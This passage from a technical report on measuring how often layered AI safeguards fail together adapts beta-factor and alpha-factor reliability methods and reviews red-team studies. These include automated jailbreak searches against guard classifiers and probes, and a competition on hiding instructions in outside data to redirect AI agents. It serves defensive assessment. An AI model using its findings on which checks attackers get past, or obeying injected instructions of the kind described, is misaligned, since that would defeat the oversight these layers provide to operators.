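#### The same input for every layer

For the second quantity, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested every safeguard on the 800 final prompts from one run of all eight searches. The predictability filter and one of the probes blocked none of the prompts and returned the model's answer every time, so their outcomes were identical to each other and to the outcomes with no safeguard. This gave the two a φ of 1.00 with each other, which could be mistaken for perfect coupling.

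The test without a safeguard revealed the mistake. The closer a layer's φ with that test is to 1, the less the layer changes the outcome. It was 1.00 for these two safeguards and 0.07 for the guard classifier, which blocked 786 of the 800 prompts. In 18 of the 21 pairs, the φ between two safeguards was within 0.04 of the lower of their two φ values with the no-safeguard test. Most of the apparent coupling therefore reflected how little at least one layer changed the outcome.

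A layer can also block many prompts while adding little protection. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses more readily, the other probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts. Its outcomes still correlated strongly with those of the unprotected model (φ = 0.965). Nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed without the probe.

#### The assembled stack

The third quantity came from attacking combinations of safeguards directly. Together, the six safeguards other than the guard classifier let attacks succeed on 57% of goals. When the six were tested separately, attackers got past every one of them on only 47% of goals, so a prediction based on the separate tests was 10 points too low. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this gap to interactions between safeguards.

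Luck in the search could explain much of it. If two runs each succeed on 74% of goals, with a φ of 0.62 between them, the joint-miss formula implies that both succeed on about 67%. So requiring success in two separate runs lowers the rate by 7 points even with no safeguards present. For the four pairs of safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked together, success rates were 7 to 9 points above the predictions. The prediction for the six-layer stack required success in six separate searches, which leaves even more room for luck.

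Interactions are clearer in the false alarms, because those tests involved no search. At least one safeguard refused 60 of 100 harmless requests when the safeguards were tested separately, but the full seven-layer stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the layers change how the model generates its answer, so a later layer may react to something that was absent when that layer was tested alone.

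Whatever causes the gap in successful attacks, an operator who combines results from separate attacks on each layer is likely to underestimate how many attacks get through the whole stack. The extra layers also added little protection. Attacks succeeded on 65% of goals against the best of the six safeguards alone, and adding the other five lowered this by only about 7 percentage points.

#### A second attack method

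Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the tests with a different automated attacker, which considered a median of 24 candidate prompts per goal, compared with 720 for the first attacker.

| Safeguard | Success with the first method | Success with the second method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard classifier | 3% | 19% |
| Aggregator | 65% | 19% |
| Each of the other five | 72% to 75% | 7% to 24% |

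The second method succeeded less often than the first in every row except the guard classifier's, where the rate rose from 3% to 19%. A larger budget can't explain the rise, because the second method had about a thirtieth of the first one's budget. Of the 64 cases where at least one method got past the guard classifier, the second method alone succeeded in 55 and both succeeded in 3.

The guard classifier appears to have stopped very few of the second method's attempts that would otherwise have worked. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of the method's attempts still failed against the classifier, but 78% failed with no safeguard at all. Against the first method, the classifier was by far the best layer, so an operator who had tested only with that method might have relied on it almost entirely.

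The finding about pairs did hold with the second method. Two runs without a safeguard had an average φ of 0.30, and no pair of safeguards exceeded this baseline by more than 0.03. The φ for pairs of safeguards fell along with the baseline, so a φ from a red-team exercise means little unless the report states which attack produced it.

#### How far the results reach

Both target models have seven billion parameters and date from 2023, and the study used single prompts from one benchmark of 100 harmful requests. The tests on shared inputs come from one run. The study does not show that safeguards around current models behave the same way, or that people would find the same weaknesses as its two automated attackers.

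Three runs were also barely enough to set the baseline. On Llama-2, φ between the first two runs without a safeguard was 0.50, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it. Adding the third run lowered the average to 0.30, which eight pairs exceeded. Attacks rarely succeeded on that model, so φ could change a lot when the outcomes for a few goals differed between runs.

An automated grader decided which answers were harmful. When it judged the same response again, its verdict changed 4.7% of the time. It also declined to judge 240 of about 8,000 responses, and a second grader classed 167 of those 240 as harmful. Counting all 240 as failed attacks would have made the safeguards look better than they were. Replacing the grader's verdicts with a person's on several hundred responses lowered the φ between runs only from 0.62 to 0.59, and no pair then had a φ above 0.59.

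Grading errors can matter more when they differ between layers. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems on which half of all attacks succeed. A grader that is right 80% of the time on each can still report success rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other, if it counts more failed attacks as successes on the first and misses more successful attacks on the second. An assessor should therefore check a sample of the grader's verdicts for each layer separately.

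### Attacks that work on more than one model

Red teams often take inputs that defeated one model and try them on others. Dziemian and colleagues did this with much newer models than Vicuna. In a competition, 464 participants tried to make AI agents carry out harmful actions by hiding instructions in outside data. The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models in the competition.

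How often an attack worked on other models depended heavily on which model it had first beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) similarly found that tasks on which attackers had beaten GPT-5 were also vulnerable on other models 82.5% of the time on average. It describes the attacks that beat the strongest model as an approximate subset of those that beat weaker ones.

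If the same pattern holds for two layers, a weak layer adds little behind a strong one, because it misses most of what the strong one misses. But some of the difference between directions comes from the layers' unequal miss rates. Suppose the strong layer misses 1% of attacks, the weak one misses 20%, and both miss 0.7%. The weak layer misses 70% of what gets past the strong one, while the strong layer misses only 3.5% of what gets past the weak one. Each figure is 3.5 times that layer's overall miss rate, so the coupling is the same in both directions. An assessor should take the share of attacks evading one layer that also evade the second, and compare it with the second layer's miss rate on the red team's other attempts rather than with zero.

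The meaning of a transfer rate also depends on how often an attack works again on the model it first defeated. Dziemian and colleagues found that many attacks did not work again, although at least half did on the Claude and GPT models. If only 60% of attacks work again on their original target, a 55% success rate on another model means that almost all the repeatable attacks transferred.

These competition results are more useful for suggesting where coupling may exist than for measuring it. Participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model and use it on another, which makes the models' weaknesses look more alike. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that models from the same provider, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, had similar vulnerabilities. This fits the evidence on shared providers, but an operator would still need to test the layers in their own stack.

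### Controls for a red-team report

Four controls would prevent most of these misreadings. The first is to also run every attack without a safeguard. In the earlier example, 8 of 200 attempts succeeded against both layers together. Suppose the red team counts harmful outcomes and each layer alone allows 20, the pattern that looked like coupling in the first table. If only 50 of the 200 attempts work without a safeguard, each layer misses 20 of those 50, or 40%. Independent layers would then jointly miss 16% of the 50, which is 8. The apparent coupling came from the other 150 attempts, which fail with or without a safeguard.

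| Control | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Every attack with no safeguard | Attacks that would have failed anyway, and layers that change nothing |
| At least three runs of each search | How much agreement the attack produces without any layer, and how much results vary by chance |
| Every layer on inputs found against each of the others | Whether one input passes both layers |
| At least two different attack methods | Whether a layer's strength, or a pair's φ, depends on one kind of attacker |

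A red team can fit these into one exercise. It attacks the unprotected system, then each layer alone, repeating every search with a new random seed or a new group of people. It then tests every input these searches produce on each layer and on the unprotected system. Finally, it attacks the assembled stack and repeats the exercise with a second method. Before starting, the operator can check whether the exercise is likely to be informative. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest two low-effort tests of the unprotected system, one with attacks and one with harmless requests. If the system resists almost every attack or refuses almost every harmless request, differences between layers will be hard to measure.

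Red-team results are evidence of coupling if, among attacks that work without a safeguard, the share that evades both layers exceeds the product of the two layers' miss rates. The evidence is stronger if the excess appears with each attack method and is larger than the variation between runs. Even then, the excess doesn't prove that the layers share a flaw, because the same attacks may be hard for both to detect.

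The red team can sometimes tell whether two layers share a fault by finding out why each one failed. They probably do if one repair makes both catch the attack, but if each needs its own repair, the attacker may have found two unrelated weaknesses. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar distinction for a group of servers. An attacker who needs a different password for each server has to repeat the work every time, whereas one who finds a defect present in all of them can get into the whole group with little extra work. A red team should therefore record how much additional work it took to get past the second layer.

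Such records matter most for physical checks, which nobody can attack hundreds of times. In *Layered Security*, Johnston (2010) draws on experience testing security at sites including nuclear facilities. He warns that layers that look unrelated may share serious weaknesses, as when several electronic systems need the same power supply, and that only a sceptical, independent assessment is likely to reveal this. He also describes at least two dozen occasions when managers declined a cheap repair to one layer because the others would remain.

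Inspectors testing a seal and a camera for an AI agreement might manage only one full red-team exercise. If the red team has a 10% chance of defeating each device and it defeats both, that result is only 10 times as likely if the devices always fail together as it is if they fail independently. The inspectors would learn more from finding that the same part caused both failures.

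## Combining the evidence into one estimate

An assessor who has taken an inventory and run some tests has to combine a judgement about what the checks share with a count of the violations that both checks missed. Reliability engineers have faced the same problem with valves, pumps and sensors for about fifty years. Their arithmetic also works for AI checks, but most of their numbers don't apply because they come from hardware.

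### The beta factor

K. N. Fleming introduced the beta factor (β) in the 1970s for nuclear power plants. It is the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables its partners. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, also interpret β as the conditional probability that a failure had a common cause, given that the component has failed.

To calculate β for two checks with the same miss rate p, let c be the share of violations that a common cause hides from both, and let q be the rate at which each check independently misses the rest. Then

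p = c + (1 − c)q

J = c + (1 − c)q²

Solving these for c and dividing by p gives

β = (J − p²) / (p(1 − 2p + J))

For two checks that each miss 10% of violations and both miss the same 4%, β = 0.03 / (0.1 × 0.84) = 0.36. The conditional miss rate is slightly higher, at 40%, because it also counts coincidental misses. Of every 100 violations that the first check misses, a common cause accounts for 36, and the second check happens to miss about 4 of the other 64.

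When failures are rare, engineers approximate J as βp + ((1 − β)p)². If two components each fail 1% of the time and β is 5%, the formula gives a joint failure rate of 0.059%, of which the common cause contributes 0.05 percentage points. Raising β to 12% roughly doubles the joint rate, to 0.13%. An error in β therefore produces a nearly proportional error in the joint failure rate.

Hard cases alone can produce a β of 0.36, even when there is no common cause to repair. The formula also assumes equal miss rates. When the rates differ, engineers often use their geometric mean, but Rausand and Lundteigen warn that this can give unrealistic results if the rates are far apart. For checks that miss 2% and 20% of cases, the geometric mean is 6.3%, and a β of 0.36 would imply that both checks miss 2.4% of cases together. The true figure cannot exceed 2%, because the first check misses only 2%.

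A known shared part should have its own term in the calculation rather than being included in β. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) describes several emergency valves that closed too slowly during a fire. All drew power from one hydraulic unit, and a recent overhaul had probably left air in its lines. The AI equivalent might be a cloud service that runs both checks. If the service is down 0.2% of the time and the stack lets cases through during an outage, the assessor can add about 0.2 percentage points to the joint miss rate without estimating blind spots.

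### Scoring a checklist

Engineers who have no failure records usually estimate β from a checklist. In a scheme that Humphreys published in 1987, an assessor grades eight factors, including separation, similarity, procedures and training, from "a" (worst) to "e" (best). Each grade carries points set by expert judgement, and β is the total divided by 50,000. The worst grade for separation adds 2,400 points and the best adds 8, so going from worst to best lowers β by almost 0.05. The worst grade on every factor gives a β of 0.30, and the best on every factor gives 0.001.

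IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has a similar checklist of 37 yes-or-no questions. Twenty are about physical design, including separation and diversity, and the others cover analysis, people and the environment. Each "yes" earns points, and a table converts the total into a β of 0.5% to 5% for the logic unit, or 1% to 10% for sensors and for the devices that act on their signals, such as valves.

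Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024), in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, combined these questions with 33 from other sources. The list covers whether redundant channels use different technologies, whether separate groups worked from separate requirements, and whether the designers avoided communicating. Most of these questions would make sense for assessing AI checks. But Knight and Leveson's programs 8 and 20 would have earned the points for designers who didn't communicate, even though they often failed together.

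The scoring is the weaker part. Rausand and Lundteigen call the points in IEC 61508 somewhat arbitrary and note that the standard doesn't explain them. Hauge and colleagues point out that an improvement such as better separation may leave β unchanged, because β changes only when the total score crosses a threshold in the table. Govardhan Rao and colleagues could not tell how many points a new question should earn, so they adopted another scoring method, which caps β at 10% if the company's safety culture is strong, 20% if it is moderate and 30% if it is poor. This method makes room for new questions, but it also relies on judgement.

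### Comparing the scores with failure records

Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas facilities. The 2013 edition of the *PDS Data Handbook* had given β values of 5% to 7% for the equipment they studied, based largely on expert judgement and nuclear data. Their new values for seven equipment groups ranged from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, all above the 10% maximum that the IEC checklist allows for this kind of equipment. These values are averages, and some facilities had no common-cause failures in certain groups while others had a great many. The 2021 edition of the handbook updated its β values again using much more field data.

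Even with failure records, the estimate of β depends on how the analyst counts. The review found 54 dangerous failures among level transmitters, 13 of them in three common-cause events that disabled nine, two and two devices. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a β of 24%. Counting each event as only two failures gives 6 out of 47, or 13%. A third method, which assumes that the transmitters work in groups of nine, gives 18%. Assessors of AI checks face the same choice when one unusual week or one attack idea produces a cluster of joint misses.

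*Towards an Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Govardhan Rao, 2026) uses records from the train manufacturer Alstom. The thesis sorts 30 common-cause events by cause and compares this breakdown with the weight the IEC checklist gives to defences against each cause.

| Cause | Share of the 30 events | Share of the checklist's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Operation, including documentation, training and maintenance | 63% | 20% |
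| Design | 34% | 52% |
| Environment | 3% | 28% |

A system with no operational defences can still get a β of 1% for its logic unit and 2% for its sensors. Govardhan Rao concludes that the checklist does not match the causes of railway failures. Thirty events from one company are not enough to confirm this, and design failures may be rare there because engineers followed the design advice. Still, people usually fill in these checklists during design, when they know least about how the system will operate. For AI checks, operation includes engineers raising thresholds, providers replacing models, and escalated cases going unread.

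Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, adapted Humphreys' scheme to software in the digital control systems of nuclear plants because they lacked data on joint software failures. They gave more weight to diversity and human interaction, replaced physical separation with the similarity of the programs' inputs, and let β run from 0.001 to 0.999. An upper limit near 1 makes sense, since identical programs contain identical defects. Shorthill and colleagues also show that an older method can mislead. It multiplies scores between 0 and 1 for 19 defences, with low scores for strong defences, so a single strong defence can make β low. If 18 defences are nearly worthless, at 0.99 each, and one scores 0.1, β is only 0.083.

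Nobody appears to have calibrated any of these scores for AI checks, and the maximum values on the hardware scales are too low for at least some of those checks. The counts in Yang's study give a β of 0.46 for Claude Haiku and Opus, which is above Humphreys' maximum of 0.30 and more than four times the IEC maximum. An assessor can use the questions but should ignore the points assigned to the answers.

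### Alpha factors

The US nuclear industry relies more on recorded failures. For a group of m similar components, the alpha factor α_k is the share of failure events in which exactly k of them fail:

α_k = n_k / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_m)

Here n_k is the number of events with k failures. In the running example, 160 of the 1,000 violations get past at least one check and 40 get past both, so α₂ is 25%. This is lower than the conditional miss rate of 40% because α₂ divides the 40 shared misses by all 160 events, while the conditional miss rate divides them by the 100 violations that one check misses.

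Analysts start with a prior distribution based on the whole industry and update it with records for the equipment in question. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) gives an example for failures to start in pairs of pumps. The prior is equivalent to 10.2 events with one failed pump and 0.43 with two, so its mean α₂, the share of failure events in which both pumps fail, is 4.1%. The records add 455.2 and 7.3 events, more than forty times as many as the prior. Bayes' rule here amounts to adding the counts, which gives 465.4 and 7.7 and lowers the mean to 1.6%.

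The counts include fractions partly because analysts split doubtful events. If two pumps failed and a third was damaged and had a one-in-ten chance of failing, the analysts record 0.9 of a double failure and 0.1 of a triple one. An assessor could treat a doubtful label the same way, counting a case as 0.8 of a violation if reviewers think it 80% likely to be one.

O'Connor and Mosleh's *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment* breaks the estimate down by cause, which makes it more like an inventory. For each cause that two components share, it multiplies the cause's share of all failures by the chance that such a failure spreads to the partner, then adds the results. In its invented example, maintenance causes 35% of pump failures, of which 3% spread, and the environment causes 50%, of which 5.7% spread. Two pumps that share maintenance staff and a room have an α₂ of 0.35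 × 0.03 + 0.50 × 0.057 = 3.9%. Two that share only an installation procedure have an α₂ of 0.1%. A similar calculation could turn rows of an AI inventory into numbers, but someone would first have to record, across many stacks, why checks missed violations.

### A worked example

Without such records, an assessor can still apply the same updating rule to the conditional miss rate. The Beta distribution, which is unrelated to the beta factor, is convenient for this. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b) and carries about as much weight as a + b past cases, of which the second check missed a and caught b.

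Suppose the inventory shows that two checks have different providers, policies and tuning data. The assessor judges that the second check will miss about 20% of the violations the first misses, and gives this judgement the weight of ten cases, which makes the prior Beta(2,8). The assessor then runs both checks on 300 violations. The first misses 30, and the second misses 12 of those 30. Adding the 12 misses and 18 catches to the prior gives Beta(14,26), with a mean of 35% and a 95% interval from 21% to 50%.

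Multiplying the mean by the first check's miss rate of 10% gives a joint miss rate of 3.5%. The 10% is an estimate from 300 cases. Allowing for uncertainty in both numbers, the joint miss rate has a 95% interval of about 1.9% to 5.6%.

The test alone would have given an estimate of 4.0% (12 out of 300), with an exact interval from 2.1% to 6.9%. The assessor's judgement lowered both the estimate and the upper limit, which is an improvement only if the judgement was sound. There is some reason to doubt that it was, because for checks that each miss 10%, the averages for models from different companies imply a conditional miss rate of 33% to 44%, and one model under two prompts would have a rate of 58%. The next table repeats the calculation with priors closer to those figures, and with one that has the original mean but eight times the weight.

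| Prior | Prior mean | After the test | Mean (95% interval) | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2,8) | 20% | Beta(14,26) | 35% (21% to 50%) | 3.5% |
| Beta(4,6) | 40% | Beta(16,24) | 40% (26% to 55%) | 4.0% |
| Beta(6,4) | 60% | Beta(18,22) | 45% (30% to 60%) | 4.5% |
| Beta(16,64) | 20% | Beta(28,82) | 25% (18% to 34%) | 2.5% |

Moving the prior mean from 20% to 60% raises the joint miss rate by one percentage point. An overconfident prior such as Beta(16,64), whose interval excludes the 40% that the test found, distorts the estimate more. Until someone has compared inventory judgements with test results for AI checks, a prior should carry no more weight than a handful of cases, and the assessor should set it before seeing the results. The choice of prior also matters less with more testing. If the second check missed 120 of 300 violations that got past the first, its estimated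 miss rate on such violations would be 39% with the Beta(2,8) prior and 41% with Beta(6,4).

### Why red-team counts need their own estimate

Adding red-team results to the same total would make the estimate depend mostly on the red team's budget. Suppose a red team gets 20 attacks past the first check, and 16 of them also pass the second. Adding these to Beta(14,26) gives Beta(30,30), with a mean of 50%. If the red team had found ten times as many attacks in the same proportion, the mean would be 73%, even though the checks and their users would be the same.

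The conditional miss rate may be about 35% for ordinary violations and 80% for attacks by people who adapt to the checks, in which case a pooled figure describes neither group. The assessor should keep separate estimates and weight them by how common each group is in use. Suppose ordinary violations get past the first check 10% of the time, and adaptive attacks 40% of the time. Ordinary violations then get past both checks 3.5% of the time, and adaptive attacks 32% of the time. If adaptive attacks account for 5% of violations, the overall joint miss rate is 0.95 × 3.5% + 0.05 × 32% = 4.9%. If they account for 20%, it is 9.2%. The report should therefore give the 32% figure alongside any average.

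Pooling is reasonable when both sets of cases come from the same kind of attacker, use the same definition of a miss, and have similar conditional miss rates.

### Three or more checks

Measuring how often each pair of checks fails together isn't enough to determine how often a larger stack fails. If three checks each miss 10% of violations, and each pair misses 4% together, all three together could miss anywhere from 0% to 4%. The table shows the two extremes for 1,000 violations.

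| Of 1,000 violations | Never all three | As often as possible |
|---|---|---|
| All three checks miss | 0 | 40 |
| Exactly two miss | 120 | 0 |
| Exactly one misses | 60 | 180 |
| None misses | 820 | 780 |

In both columns, each check alone misses 100 violations and each pair together misses 40. All three together miss none of these violations in one column and still miss 40 in the other.

The stack's place in this range depends on what causes the coupling. If a quarter of violations are hard and each check independently misses 40% of those, all three miss 0.25 × 0.4³ = 1.6% of violations. If a common fault hides 3.6% of violations from every check, and the remaining misses are independent, all three still miss about 3.6%. Both explanations fit the pairwise results exactly, but adding a third check removes more than half of the joint misses under the first and about a tenth under the second.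 Measuring how often all three checks miss the same violation can therefore help an assessor distinguish between the two causes.

The simple beta-factor model assumes that a common cause disables every component. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a refinement that adds a parameter for the chance that a third component fails once two have failed. Norwegian engineers have set it to 0.5 by expert judgement, which would give 2% here, but there is no particular reason why that value should suit AI checks.

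A better approach is to run all three checks on the same cases and count the violations that all three miss, although this can leave few cases for measuring the third check. In the worked example, only 12 of the 300 violations got past the first two checks. If a third check misses 6 of those 12, the exact interval for its miss rate on such cases runs from 21% to 79%. The stack as a whole then misses 6 of 300, or 2%, with an interval from 0.7% to 4.3%.

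Pairwise results do set limits on how often the whole stack fails. When one objection is enough, the stack can't miss more violations than its best pair, so anyone with only pairwise data can use the lowest pairwise miss rate as a ceiling. Strong coupling also sets a floor. If each pair missed 7% of violations together instead of 4%, at least 4% would get past all three layers.

### When to use the upper limit

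An estimate is the right number for comparing two designs, because errors in either direction matter about equally. An upper limit is better for deciding whether a stack is safe enough. If an operator may let at most 5% of violations through, the estimate of 3.5% meets that requirement, but the upper end of its interval, 5.6%, does not. If both checks kept missing 4% of test cases together, the test would need nearly 2,000 violations to bring the upper end of the exact interval below 5%.

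The choice of limit depends on what the assessor has measured. The upper limit is safer when a joint miss would do irreversible harm, when the test produced only a few joint misses, or when important rows of the inventory are still marked "unknown".

| Available evidence | Upper limit for the joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| Joint misses of the whole stack | Upper end of the interval for that count |
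| Joint misses of pairs only | Upper end for the best pair |
| Separate miss rates only | Upper end for the best single check |
| No results for the expected kind of attack | None below 100% |

If only each check's separate miss rate were known, the limit for the worked example would be 14%, the upper end of the interval for a check that missed 30 of 300 violations. These limits hold only for cases like the ones in the test. If attackers can choose their method, the limit for the worst kind of attack applies.

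### What to report

A joint miss rate is hard to use without the conditions that produced it. For the worked example, a short statement might read:

The stack stops a case if either check objects. In a test on 300 distinct violations from ordinary use, which neither developer had seen, both checks missed 12, each missed another 18 that the other caught, and both caught the remaining 252. Escalations to a human count as misses. With a Beta(2,8) prior, chosen before the test, for the rate at which one check misses violations the other has missed, the joint miss rate is 3.5% (95% interval 1.9% to 5.6%). Without the prior, it is 4.0% (2.1% to 6.9%). In a separate red-team exercise, 16 of the 20 attacks that passed the first check also passed the second.

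The full report should add the model versions, prompts, thresholds, test dates, number of failed red-team attempts, results for each source of cases, and inventory rows that remain unknown. Giving the result with and without the prior lets readers who distrust the judgement behind the prior ignore it.

Version records matter for the prior too. Ma and colleagues found that the nuclear regulator's software still used general distributions from 2005, although the regulator's published updates had listed newer ones since 2007. The mean α₂ for pairs was 4.1% in the older set and 2.6% in the newer one.

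### When to estimate again

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version, prompt or threshold in one check | That check's miss rate and its overlap with the others | Tests of every group of checks that includes it |
| New training data for one or both checks | The assumption that they rely on different cues | The inventory and the joint tests |
| New kinds of case in ordinary use | The mix of easy and hard violations | Tests on a fresh sample, with results for each kind |
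| A new attacker or attack method | The red-team estimate | Red-teaming of each check and of the whole stack |
| A change in staffing or in the handling of escalations | The rule for what counts as a miss | A count of what happens to escalated cases |

The assessor can still use old results in the new estimate by giving them less weight. After a minor model update, for example, dividing both parameters of Beta(14,26) by four gives Beta(3.5,6.5), which keeps the mean of 35% but counts as only ten cases. If the updated check then misses 9 of 15 violations that its partner missed, the new mean is 50%. Keeping the old results at full weight would have given 42% and understated the change. After a switch to a different base model, the old counts deserve little or no weight.

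Some changes come without notice, like the model substitution in Yang's study. An operator can catch some of them by logging the model version reported with each verdict and running a fixed set of violations through every check each week. If a check suddenly starts missing different violations, that is a reason to repeat the joint test, even if the check's overall miss rate hasn't changed.
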